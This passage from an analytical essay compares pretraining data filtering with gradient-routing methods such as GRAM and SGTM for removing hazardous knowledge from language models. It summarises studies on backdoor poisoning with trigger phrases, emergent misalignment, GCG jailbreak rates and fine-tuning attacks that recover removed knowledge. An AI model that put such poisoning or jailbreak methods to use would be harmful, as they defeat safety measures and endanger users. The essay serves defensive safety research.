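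A developer might be able to build a reasonably clean retain pool by choosing sources unlikely to contain hazardous material, such as cookery sites. But a pool made from 10% of a 12.5-trillion-token corpus would contain 1.25 trillion tokens, too many to check by hand. On Wikipedia, where the retain pool came from articles with imperfect topic labels, SGTM still produced more forgetting than filtering did. This shows that SGTM can tolerate a few errors in the pool, but no experiment in the SGTM paper varies the number of errors.

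All of GRAM's labels were accurate, and text without a label was identified as unlabelled. This partial labelling is easier to deal with than a corpus in which hazardous documents are labelled "harmless". GRAM would treat such a mislabelled document as core data. Usually, either the core alone or the core and a randomly chosen module would learn from it, so the right module would often be absent when it was needed.

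Roland and colleagues also had to change GRAM's architecture to get good results with missing labels. They reduced the core MLP to 95% of the baseline's size and each module to 1.25%, or about 61 hidden units per layer instead of 512. They don't explain why smaller modules were necessary. One likely reason is that every module now trained on half of the general text, so larger modules would have learned more general knowledge that was lost when they were deleted. Deleting the modules leaves an MLP 5% smaller than the filtered model's, which may account for some of the difference on core text.

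It is also unclear how long the forgetting would last. GRAM's 0.60 and SGTM's Spanish losses were measured before any further training. If the remaining parameters had learned to rely on the deleted ones, those models could predict the subject badly while still holding knowledge that fine-tuning would quickly restore. It is somewhat reassuring that gradient routing kept its advantage on the tree stories after retraining on 64 examples, but that experiment used a much smaller model and a very simple subject.

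### Rivals that the experiments left out

In the GRAM experiment, a developer could have discarded the unlabelled half of the data and filtered the rest, which had accurate labels. The model would then have seen none of the four subjects. It would have had about 4 billion tokens of general text instead of 8 billion, and could have trained on them twice to use the same compute. This would probably have made it somewhat worse at general text, but would have removed the four subjects as thoroughly as labels allow. A commercial developer would lose much more by discarding half its corpus.

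Cloud and colleagues tested a filter that discards unlabelled data in a small navigation task. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost, and the researchers wanted it to reach the diamond. Each attempt began with a random choice of which squares the training software could check. The agent could see which squares these were, so it could learn to behave differently when the software couldn't check it.

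Data filtering trained the network only on attempts that ended on a square the software could check, and the network failed to learn the task however long it trained. Gradient routing used the labelled attempts to train one part of the network to reach the diamond and another to reach the ghost, and it trained normally on the unlabelled attempts. When the software could check 5% of squares, the diamond part alone did about as well as the other methods did with 30%. This is probably weak evidence about text, because a document on virology has no visible mark showing the model whether anyone has labelled it.

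The most obvious alternative to gradient routing is to train a classifier on the labelled examples and use it to filter the rest. None of the three studies tested this; they compared gradient routing with filters that removed only the labelled examples.

In two of the three experiments, the unlabelled text would have been easy for such a classifier to find. A search for the six words that defined the forget set would have found every unlabelled tree story, and ordinary language-detection software would have found nearly all the unlabelled Spanish. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the software would have needed to catch about 99.3% of those tokens for filtering to match SGTM's forgetting, and the filtered model would then have been better at English. GRAM's subjects are harder to classify, especially where virology overlaps with general biology, but 10 million labelled tokens of each would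 have been plenty to train a classifier.

For hazardous text, a recall of 99% or more may be out of reach. Rathi and Radford's classifiers for medicine still made errors after considerable work. A developer could use a classifier to find as much of the hazardous text as possible, and add gradient routing so that absorption limits the harm from what the classifier misses. The run with 1% of the Spanish unlabeled suggests that this combination could bring forgetting close to that of a perfect filter, but would noticeably reduce general ability.

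Shilov and colleagues chose the missing stories at random, and random gaps are the easiest for a classifier to fill. They describe the missing share as the false negative rate of a hypothetical classifier, so they could reply that the missing 20% is whatever the developer's best classifier failed to find, and that training another on the same labels would not help. But the examples that a good classifier misses usually have something in common that makes them hard to recognise, so they would not be a random selection. In their summary of the GRAM work, Roland and colleagues list non-random errors among the questions they have yet to study.

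## When errors follow a pattern and subjects overlap

A classifier trained on English research papers may miss material on the same subject that is written in Russian, posted in a forum thread, or about a branch of the subject that the examples left out. A whole missed style, language or subtopic may have nothing similar among the labelled examples, unlike text whose labels researchers hide at random.

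### Whether absorption reaches unfamiliar text

Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, expects absorption to work on mislabelled text in general, as long as the reserved part of the network is large enough to hold the hazardous knowledge. That part must also respond to the missed document. Roland and colleagues include this condition when they explain absorption, since they expect a module to collect the updates from unlabelled examples that are similar to the labelled ones. The two-part calculation from the discussion of random errors shows how much this could matter. Its result is in the first row below. The other rows use the same equations for unfamiliar text that activates the removable part less strongly:

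| Activity of the removable part on the missed text | Share of the answer it already supplies | Share of the answer left after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

A filtered model would end with the full answer (a share of 1). When the removable part is only a tenth as active as usual, gradient routing is hardly better than filtering, because that part starts with less of the answer and also takes a smaller share of the correction. These numbers are illustrative. Researchers have not measured how strongly a module trained on virology papers responds to virology written in other ways.

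Some earlier results suggest that specialised parameters also respond to text that they were not trained on. When Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology words, the loss also rose on the rest of the virology text. But words such as "virus" and "vaccine" appear in most writing on the subject, so this is weak evidence about documents that use slang or another language. The GRAFT experiments used a monitor that missed whole kinds of cheating, and the results depended on which kinds it missed. However, those experiments concerned behaviour learned by trial and error.

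A commenter on Nardo's essay also worried that earlier layers, which the developer keeps, may learn the hazardous material, because gradients from a missed document pass back into them through the reserved parameters. The commenter gave a 63% chance that the network would still learn significantly more of it than a filtered model. The experiments with randomly missing labels are evidence against this, but they do not resolve the question for unfamiliar text.

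Roland and colleagues leave this case to future research, but existing methods would be enough to test it directly. Researchers could label every virology paper in GRAM's corpus except those on one family of viruses, then delete the module and measure the model's performance on questions about that family.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues came closest to testing realistic errors on text when they removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They took their labels from Wikipedia's automatic classification service, which scores each article on 64 topics, and added no errors of their own. They kept only the highest-scoring topic for each article, so an article on malaria might count as medicine even if it explains the parasite's life cycle in detail. These errors follow a pattern, because the missed biology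 is in articles that are mainly about something else.

The researchers compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed the articles labelled as biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, the topics most likely to contain unlabelled biology. Every model trained for the same number of steps. The researchers tested the models on 5,000 held-out articles from each subcategory and averaged the losses over three runs.

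They then converted the losses into compute penalties relative to the unfiltered baseline:

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters' penalties on general knowledge are negative, meaning the filtered models did better than the baseline, because those models spent more of their training on general articles. The baseline would have needed 10% more compute to match the weak filter and 15% more to match the strict one. Shilov and colleagues report SGTM's penalty on general knowledge as 5% in some places and 6% in others.

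Comparing SGTM only with the baseline understates how much performance it gives up, because a developer's real alternative is a filter. On general knowledge, SGTM matched a baseline trained with 95% of the compute, while the weak filter matched one trained with 110%. Choosing SGTM over the weak filter is therefore equivalent to losing about 14% of the compute. The difference was larger in the neighbouring subjects, at 62% for SGTM and 93% for the weak filter.

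Compared with the strict filter, SGTM removed more biology and kept nearly twice as much of the neighbouring subjects (62% of the baseline's compute against 33%). Shilov and colleagues see this as a sign of robustness to labelling errors, because the SGTM model learned some medicine and chemistry from articles that the strict filter discarded, but less biology from them than the weak filter's model did. Throughout training, whenever the models had the same loss on other subjects, the SGTM model had the highest loss on biology.

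Their explanation is plausible, but the strict filter's result complicates it. If the biology hidden in neighbouring articles had taught the model much, removing those articles should have made a large difference, but it only reduced the equivalent compute on biology from 5% to 4%. There may have been little hidden biology to absorb, or the models may have learned about as much from general articles. SGTM was also worse at biology than a model that had never seen the neighbouring articles. Absorption could explain this if biology in general articles, such as a biography of a naturalist, also went into the parameters the researchers deleted. SGTM's weaker general knowledge could also explain part of it.

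The biology test consists of articles that the classification service recognised as biology. If the service consistently puts some kind of biology under another topic, that kind is both mislabelled in the training data and missing from the test. The experiment is good evidence that SGTM can cope with biology mixed into other articles when all of them are written in the same encyclopedic style. It is much weaker evidence about how SGTM handles a kind of biology that the service never recognises.

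### Lowering the threshold

Supporters of filtering can respond to poor labels by removing more text. Rathi and Radford agree that errors do harm. Their best token classifier already disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and they made it worse by flipping its labels at random. For a classifier with accuracy a and a flip rate r, the new error rate is:

error = 1 − a × (1 − r) − r × (1 − a)

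When 89% of the labels are correct, flipping 5% of all labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. In models of up to 521 million parameters, small increases like this made filtering much less effective, while further increases did progressively less damage.

The proposed remedy was to combine a lower threshold with a larger model. To test it, the researchers used loss masking at several thresholds and trained models of different sizes at each. As the models grew, more aggressive filtering gave a better balance between high loss on medical text and low loss on other text, but it also made the models worse at everything.

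Rathi and Radford conclude that even bad classifiers can make good filters, but they varied the threshold only for their best classifier. Whether a poor one would work depends on how it ranks the text it misses. Suppose a classifier misses 100 laboratory protocols written as forum posts. If the posts all score higher than 95% of harmless documents, the developer can remove them by discarding about 5% of the harmless text. If their scores are spread out like those of harmless documents, catching 90 of the 100 means discarding about 90% of the corpus.

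A lower threshold therefore helps catch borderline documents but does little about a style the classifier doesn't recognise. The developer can't easily tell which problem it has, because it hasn't identified the missed posts. The developer could ask experts to write or find hazardous examples in many styles and languages, then check how the classifier scores them.

### Training a classifier on weak labels

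Rathi and Radford also tried to get good classifiers from poor labels. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole documents or sentences, and every token in them took the same label, so even the word "the" counted as medical in a medical document. Token classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly less accurate than one trained on labels for individual tokens. Language models trained on data filtered with these classifiers had a slightly worse trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge, and the difference grew with model size.

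In a second experiment, the researchers trained a deliberately weak classifier, built on a 13-million-parameter language model, on at most half of the labelled data. They used it to label the other half, then trained a stronger classifier, built on their 224-million-parameter model, on those labels. The stronger classifier was more accurate than the weak one at classifying tokens but consistently worse at classifying documents. This may be partly because a document provides hundreds of token labels but only one document label.

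These results are encouraging for errors that other labels contradict. The word "the" is labeled medical in one document and harmless in thousands of others, so the classifier can learn that it doesn't indicate medical content. But when the labels miss a whole style of writing, no other labels contradict the error. If every protocol written as a forum post is labeled harmless, a stronger classifier will learn that such posts are harmless, and may reproduce the mistake more faithfully than a weak one.

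Rathi and Radford tested their token classifiers against labels from the sparse autoencoder, and they describe those labels as "noisy in systematic ways". A classifier that repeated the labels' errors could therefore still get a high accuracy score.

### When useful and harmful knowledge overlap

More accurate labels reduce the harmless text lost by mistake, but even with perfect labels, removing dual-use text would also remove useful knowledge from subjects that depend on the hazardous one. The Wikipedia results show this on a small scale. The weak filter removed no articles labelled as medicine, chemistry or environment, yet the model still got worse at those subjects, with a penalty of 7%. Shilov and colleagues would expect a larger penalty from a perfect filter, since it would also remove the biology inside those articles.

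Gradient routing has the same limit. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that no method may be able to separate a hazardous capability cleanly from a useful one when the two overlap a lot, and Anthropic calls this a deeper open problem for both filtering and GRAM. The GRAM experiments are a mild test of this problem because virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp have little in common. The core score also averages over web pages, computer code and general papers, so it might barely change if the model got worse at ordinary biology, the subject closest to virology.

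If harmful knowledge can't be separated from useful knowledge, the developer can still decide who gets access to both. Rathi and Radford think the developer of a closed model could make a full version for trusted users by training the filtered model on the removed text. They expect this training to be fairly cheap for the developer but still expensive for an attacker. Biologists without special access would still have only the weaker, filtered model.

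A capable model might also work out hazardous knowledge from harmless text. Nardo expects a sufficiently capable model to learn dangerous information whenever it helps to predict the remaining training documents, and suspects that leading models already do this. When Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues posted their summary of GRAM on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether the method would still be useful once models could re-derive whatever was missing. One reply argued that it would, because a user might first have to give the model a huge amount of virology to read, which takes compute and gives the developer of a closed model a chance to notice. With an open-weight model, the user would still need the compute, but the developer would not be able to see what the user was doing.

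### Labelling documents at the source

People who write hazardous documents usually know what is in them, so they could do some of the labelling. Some already add a canary string, a distinctive sequence of characters that lets developers find a document and exclude it from training. Nardo points out that the Alignment Research Center does this for material about its tests of power-seeking in AI systems.

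Nardo proposes a standard canary string for each category of hazard, such as CANARY_CYBER_OFFENSIVE for methods of attacking computer systems. Separate categories would matter most for gradient routing. A general warning is enough for a developer who wants to discard a document, but a developer using GRAM must also know which module to train on it.

Nardo also wants authors to describe the danger in plain language. For instance, an author might note that a piece of code contains the exact patterns a safety filter looks for, and that attackers could word their inputs to avoid them. The author could also point to particular lines or sections, which would help with long documents that are mostly harmless. These notes would also help a labeller who lacks the expertise to recognise the danger.

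Nardo reports no trial of either idea, and both depend on authors' cooperation. Neither would help with existing papers and web pages unless someone went back to mark them. Copies, quotations and translations could easily lose the marker. Anyone looking for dangerous documents could also search for the string and use a precise description to decide which ones to read first.

Labels from authors would have their own pattern, because careful researchers would add them and careless or malicious writers would not. A developer who treated every unlabeled document as safe would miss most of the dangerous text from careless or malicious writers. The labels might be more useful as accurate examples for training a classifier, although it could again struggle with text unlike what careful researchers write.

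### Selecting text by its effect on the model

All these labels describe what a text contains. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) instead selects training examples by how they would change a model. The paper studies a problem in which fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data can make a model easier to jailbreak, even though none of the examples looks harmful, so a filter that reads the content has little to detect.

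Their method, SimpleLoRIF, calculates the gradient that each example would produce in the last four blocks of layers of a language model. It compresses the gradient for each weight matrix into two short lists of numbers, u and v, with 32 numbers in each. The similarity between examples 1 and 2 is then:

similarity = Σ (u₁ · u₂) × (v₁ · v₂)

The sum runs over the matrices, and each dot multiplies two lists number by number and adds the results. A high similarity means training on either example would push the model in much the same direction.

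The researchers first tried this on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They used gradients to compare 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones with the harmful answers. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model, where chance would give 50%. Both models had already trained on the insecure code, so these figures measure how well the method traces a known problem back to its source.

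For the filtering test, the researchers used Tulu 3, a collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. They compared each example with 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset and removed the 20% with the most similar gradients. A language model acting as a judge removed another 20% for comparison, based on what the examples contained. The table gives the success rate of GCG, a jailbreak that adds an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request, averaged over three training runs:

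| Fine-tuned model | All examples | Judge removes 20% | Gradients remove 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Removing examples based on their content barely helped, while removing them based on their gradients lowered the success rate for all three models. The models' general abilities mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data. The gradients came from a separate Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, so a developer may be able to score data with a much smaller model than the one it trains.

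The two filters also chose different examples. The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of each of three mathematics collections, while the gradient filter removed 7.9%, 17.2% and 19.4%. In the collection where the gradient filter removed 7.9%, Reddy and colleagues report that the removed examples more often contained error messages from failed Python programs, but they do not claim that such messages make a model less safe.

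A similar method applied to pre-training might find influential text that a subject classifier misses, and Rathi and Radford suggest research in this direction. But Reddy and colleagues measured how readily a model complies with harmful requests, not what it knows.

Computing time would be another obstacle. Scoring the fine-tuning examples took eight graphics processors about an hour. At the same rate per document, scoring the 410 million documents in the main *Deep Ignorance* corpus would take about 3,500 processor-hours, over a fifth of the time needed to train one of those models. Longer documents would take more time.

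The method also needs examples of what to look for, so unfamiliar text is a problem for it too. A developer might compare every document with a collection of hazardous research papers. A gradient reflects how a text is written as well as what it teaches, so a protocol in a forum post could resemble other forum posts more than the papers. The method would find the post if the shared knowledge affected the gradient more than the style did, but otherwise it would miss the same documents as a content classifier.

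## Whether errors and costs grow with model size

Researchers have tested these methods on models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so nobody knows whether the results will hold at that scale. A larger model might learn more from each hazardous document that the labels miss. Each additional filtered version of a larger model also costs more to train.

### Why a few missed documents might matter more

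Shilov and colleagues expect filtering to get harder as models grow. Large models need fewer examples to learn something, so they might learn a dangerous capability from the few documents that a filter misses. The main evidence they cite is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025). That study measured how many malicious documents an attacker must add to the pre-training text to plant a hidden behaviour, such as producing gibberish whenever a certain phrase appears. About 250 documents worked equally well on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

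The result suggests that the attack depends on the number of malicious documents rather than their share of the corpus, since the attacker would need more of them for a larger corpus if ordinary text diluted their effect. This would make filtering harder as the corpus grows, because a classifier that misses a fixed share of hazardous text lets through ten times as many hazardous documents when the corpus is ten times larger. To keep the number of missed documents constant, the developer would have to cut the miss rate by a factor of ten.

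Poisoned and mislabelled documents are both rare, and both get past the developer's checks. But an attacker designs every poisoned document to teach the same simple lesson, using a phrase that rarely occurs elsewhere. Missed virology papers each teach different facts, and a model may need to see a fact several times before it can use it. The closest natural equivalent to a poisoning attack would be one dangerous protocol copied to hundreds of websites in a form the classifier did not recognise.

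The *Deep Ignorance* results also suggest that the figure of 250 documents does not carry over directly to knowledge. The study's filter probably missed tens of thousands of hazardous documents, yet the filtered models scored close to chance on the cloze questions. Most of the missed documents may have contained little of the knowledge tested, so the result doesn't rule out harm from a few especially informative ones.

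### What happened as models grew

Three studies trained the same kind of model at several sizes, increasing the training text in proportion to the number of parameters. In all three, removal improved with size, at least relative to an unfiltered model.

| Method | Model sizes | Labels | Change with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering tokens or documents | 61 million to 1.8 billion | From an imperfect classifier | Compute slowdown on medicine rose, to over 7,000 for removing tokens and about 30 for removing documents |
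| GRAM, adapters and filtering | 50 million to 5 billion | Complete | Compute ratio on forgotten subjects fell |
| SGTM | 8 million to 64 million | Some hidden at random | Leakage fell |

The token-filtering trend is the most direct evidence against the worry about missed examples. Rathi and Radford used the same classifiers at every model size, so the largest model trained on about 30 times as many missed medical tokens as the smallest. Filtering still became more effective relative to the baseline as models grew.

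They explain this with the power law that relates loss to training compute C. On medical text, the loss of the filtered models fell more slowly as compute increased:

unfiltered loss = a × C^(−α)  filtered loss = a′ × C^(−α′), with α′ smaller than α

Setting the two losses equal gives the compute that an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered one. Dividing the filtered model's compute by that amount gives:

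slowdown = k × C^(1 − α′/α)

where k is a constant. The slowdown grows with compute whenever α′ is smaller than α. If α′ were half of α, for example, 100 times as much compute would increase the slowdown tenfold.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, a pattern they call "U-shaped" scaling. Sufficiently capable models might learn dangerous skills from the few samples the filter misses, or from documents that a search tool adds to the prompt. Rathi and Radford recommend experiments above 7 billion parameters. They expect filtering to remain useful even if the trend reverses, because a model that lacks the knowledge would have to reason at length in writing about a dangerous task, which would give a separate monitoring system more chances to notice.

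### GRAM and adapters up to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes on between 1 billion and 99 billion tokens of general text. They kept text on the four specialised subjects at 1% of that amount. They compared GRAM and adapters with a filtered model trained on general text and virology. With virology switched on, they measured how well each method removed knowledge of cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp.

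As the models grew, all three methods became better at removal. The compute ratio on the forgotten subjects fell, while performance on general text held up. GRAM and adapters stayed close to filtering at every size, and there was no sign that GRAM overtakes filtering in larger models when the labels are complete.

The researchers tentatively suggest that the gap widens because more of a larger baseline's improvement on nuclear physics papers comes from learning nuclear physics, which a filtered model cannot learn from other data. A small baseline improves mainly by learning general English, which the filtered model learns too.

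The conversion from loss to compute could also explain part of the trend. Each model size has its own fitted learning curve, so if the larger models' curves were flatter, the ratio could fall even though the percentage gap in loss stayed the same.

The largest GRAM model, with 5 billion parameters, also had an unusually high ratio on virology, the subject it was supposed to keep. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in batching. In this experiment, the smaller GRAM models used unmixed batches, which produced weaker modules, so the researchers sampled the specialised text more often to compensate. They switched to mixed batches for the largest model but kept the extra sampling. A dotted line on their chart marks their guess at where the virology result should have been, close to filtering and adapters, but they did not repeat the run to check.

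The switch is unlikely to explain the wider gap on forgotten subjects, because mixed batches barely affected forgetting in the test at 200 million parameters.

The researchers trained three models per method at each size up to 800 million parameters, but only one at 2 billion and one at 5 billion. They chose the learning rate and batch size for the larger models by extending trends from models of 50 to 400 million parameters. All the methods shared those settings, so a poor choice would not obviously favour any of them. Small differences between methods at the two largest sizes mean little because each method was run only once there.

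### SGTM's falling leakage

Of these methods, only SGTM has been tested at several model sizes with labels that researchers deliberately hid. In the experiments on bilingual stories, larger models had less leakage whatever share of the Spanish was unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues reserved the same number of attention heads and hidden units at every size, so leakage fell even though the reserved part was a smaller share of the larger models.

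Leakage is a proportion, however, and larger models also trained on more unlabelled Spanish. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the 64-million-parameter model learned the equivalent of 965,000 tokens, a leakage of about 0.0067. An 8-million-parameter model with an eighth of the data would train on about 18 million unlabelled tokens, and would need a leakage of about 0.054 to learn as much. If the smaller model's leakage was below 0.054, the larger model learned more Spanish in total, despite its lower leakage. The total is the relevant measure if a fixed number of examples is enough, as in the poisoning study.

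Larger models also had more labelled Spanish to train the reserved parameters, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the extra labels and how much from model size. A developer who trains a larger model may not have more correctly labelled weapons documents.

### A wider gap can hide growing knowledge

A larger filtered model can fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still predict text about the forgotten subject better than a smaller filtered model does. In the illustration where α′ is half of α, 100 times as much compute makes the slowdown ten times larger. But the larger filtered model also has a lower loss on medical text, and an unfiltered model would need ten times as much compute to match it as to match the smaller filtered model.

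The slowdowns of the 1.8-billion-parameter models can be converted into model sizes. Because compute grows with the square of model size, dividing 1.8 billion by the square root of the slowdown gives the size of an unfiltered model that would do equally well on medical text:

- about 330 million parameters for document filtering (a slowdown of 30)
- about 22 million for token removal (a slowdown of 7,000), though this is an extrapolation below the smallest baseline

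The same reasoning applies to GRAM. Training compute grew roughly 10,000-fold between the smallest and largest models. If the ratio on nuclear physics had halved over that range, the largest model would still match a baseline trained with about 5,000 times as much compute as the baseline matched by the smallest model. It would predict nuclear physics papers better than the smallest model because it had learned more English, mathematics and general science.

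How much the model could help an attacker depends on the dangerous knowledge it retains, not on how far it lags behind an unfiltered version the attacker cannot use. A falling compute ratio shows that removal keeps pace with scale in relative terms, but a very large filtered model could still help someone build a weapon. Average loss can also miss a single important procedure, so the measured trends can be accurate and the worry about rare documents still justified.

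### Later fine-tuning on larger models

Rathi and Radford also measured how much fine-tuning on PubMed articles each model needed to match the unfiltered model of the same size. As a share of pre-training compute, larger models needed less fine-tuning under every removal method. The share fell faster for RMU, the unlearning method, so filtering's advantage over RMU grew with size. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing loss masking took 3 times as many and undoing token removal took 13 times as many.

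RMU looked best before the attack, with a loss on medical text of 10.73, about three times that of the token-removal model. Once the attack began, that loss fell steeply within a couple of steps.

GRAM's larger models seemed to resist fine-tuning better, but the attacker had a fixed budget. Glarou and Jaggi instead let the attacker continue until the model had caught up. The amount of text needed to undo document filtering then did not grow between 113 million and 1 billion parameters, although pre-training compute rose about 80-fold.

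One result is more encouraging for developers who want refusals. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on their models' internal activity to separate medical tokens from other tokens. The classifiers worked less well on small token-filtered models than on the baseline, but the difference shrank as the models grew.

### Missing labels have only been tested in small models

The largest GRAM models were trained with complete labels. In the pre-training experiments by Cloud, Shilov, Roland and their colleagues, no model trained with missing labels had more than 400 million parameters. Ward and colleagues used incomplete labels with a 32-billion-parameter model, but they were fine-tuning it to remove cheating rather than keeping knowledge out of it during pre-training.

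The 5-billion-parameter results are weak evidence of what would happen with missing labels, because GRAM needed much smaller modules to forget well when half the labels were missing, and Roland and colleagues have not tested that design at other model sizes. A useful experiment would train GRAM with the smaller modules at 2 or 5 billion parameters, again with half the labels missing, and compare it with a model trained on data filtered by a classifier that learned from the remaining labels.

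### Paying for several versions

Whether cost favours GRAM and adapters depends on how many versions of the model the developer needs. The table shows the cost of five versions of the 800-million-parameter model, one with general knowledge only and four with one specialised subject each. Both columns are relative to an ordinary model, which counts as 1.

| Method | Training compute | Parameters to store |
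|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 5 | 5 |
| Filtered base, full copy fine-tuned per subject | 1 | 5 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 1 | 5 |
| Filtered base plus adapters | 1 | About 1.25 |
| GRAM | 1 | About 1.25 |

The four GRAM modules or adapters together add about 25% to the model's parameters. Five separate models would have 4 billion parameters in total, while one GRAM model has about 1 billion. The difference matters most when some versions have few users, because a separate model takes up memory even when nobody is using it.

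The equal training compute comes from shortening the training. Running a module makes a batch more expensive, so Roland and colleagues multiply the planned length by:

λ = baseline compute ÷ compute the planned GRAM or adapter run would use

If a module ran on a quarter of all tokens, the 800-million-parameter model would use about 1.5% more compute, and λ would be about 0.985. The researchers would then cut training by 1.5%.

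A developer who wants only one restricted model, perhaps for an open-weight release, needs one training run whichever method they choose. GRAM's saving then disappears, and its main remaining advantage is better forgetting when labels are missing. The same advantage would have to justify SGTM's compute penalty of 5% or 6% on general knowledge, which would be worth $5 million or $6 million on a $100 million training run. Shilov and colleagues measured the penalty only at 254 million parameters, so it could be smaller or larger in a commercial model.

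### The cost of better labels

All these methods need a classifier, but it takes a smaller share of the compute as the model grows. By the usual rule of thumb, running Rathi and Radford's 224-million-parameter token classifier over the training text takes at least 4% of the compute needed to train the 1.8-billion-parameter model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the same classifier would take less than 0.2%.

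A developer could use some of that saving for a larger classifier, but the gains may be modest. Enlarging the classifier's language models from 61 million to 224 million parameters raised its F1 on web text from 0.877 to 0.894. Still, more accurate classifiers generally made better filters for models of up to 521 million parameters when each classifier removed exactly 20% of tokens.

The harder problem may be finding a labeller that understands the material better than the model being trained. Rathi and Radford used labels from systems far more capable than their own models. The developer of a leading model has no such system and would have to rely on human experts or its own earlier models.

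### Engineering and production use

Gradient routing also takes more engineering than filtering. GRAM gives the core and each module their own optimiser so that the software can update some parameters and leave the rest unchanged. The odd result at 5 billion parameters shows how a setting that worked in smaller models can be wrong in a larger one, where repeating the run takes the most compute.

Leading developers also use different architectures. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that they tested simple transformers rather than modern mixture-of-experts models, and GRAM's experiments also used dense networks. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, but only after they have been trained.

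Models trained with SGTM or GRAM have not been through instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, whereas token-filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters have been through chat and refusal training. During these later stages, the core could learn some of the knowledge that pre-training had kept in the modules. To prevent this, the developer might have to label the instruction data too and decide which modules should be active for each example.

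Two of GRAM's researchers work at Anthropic, which also helped supply the computing power for the scaling experiments. Anthropic says it does not use GRAM in its production models.
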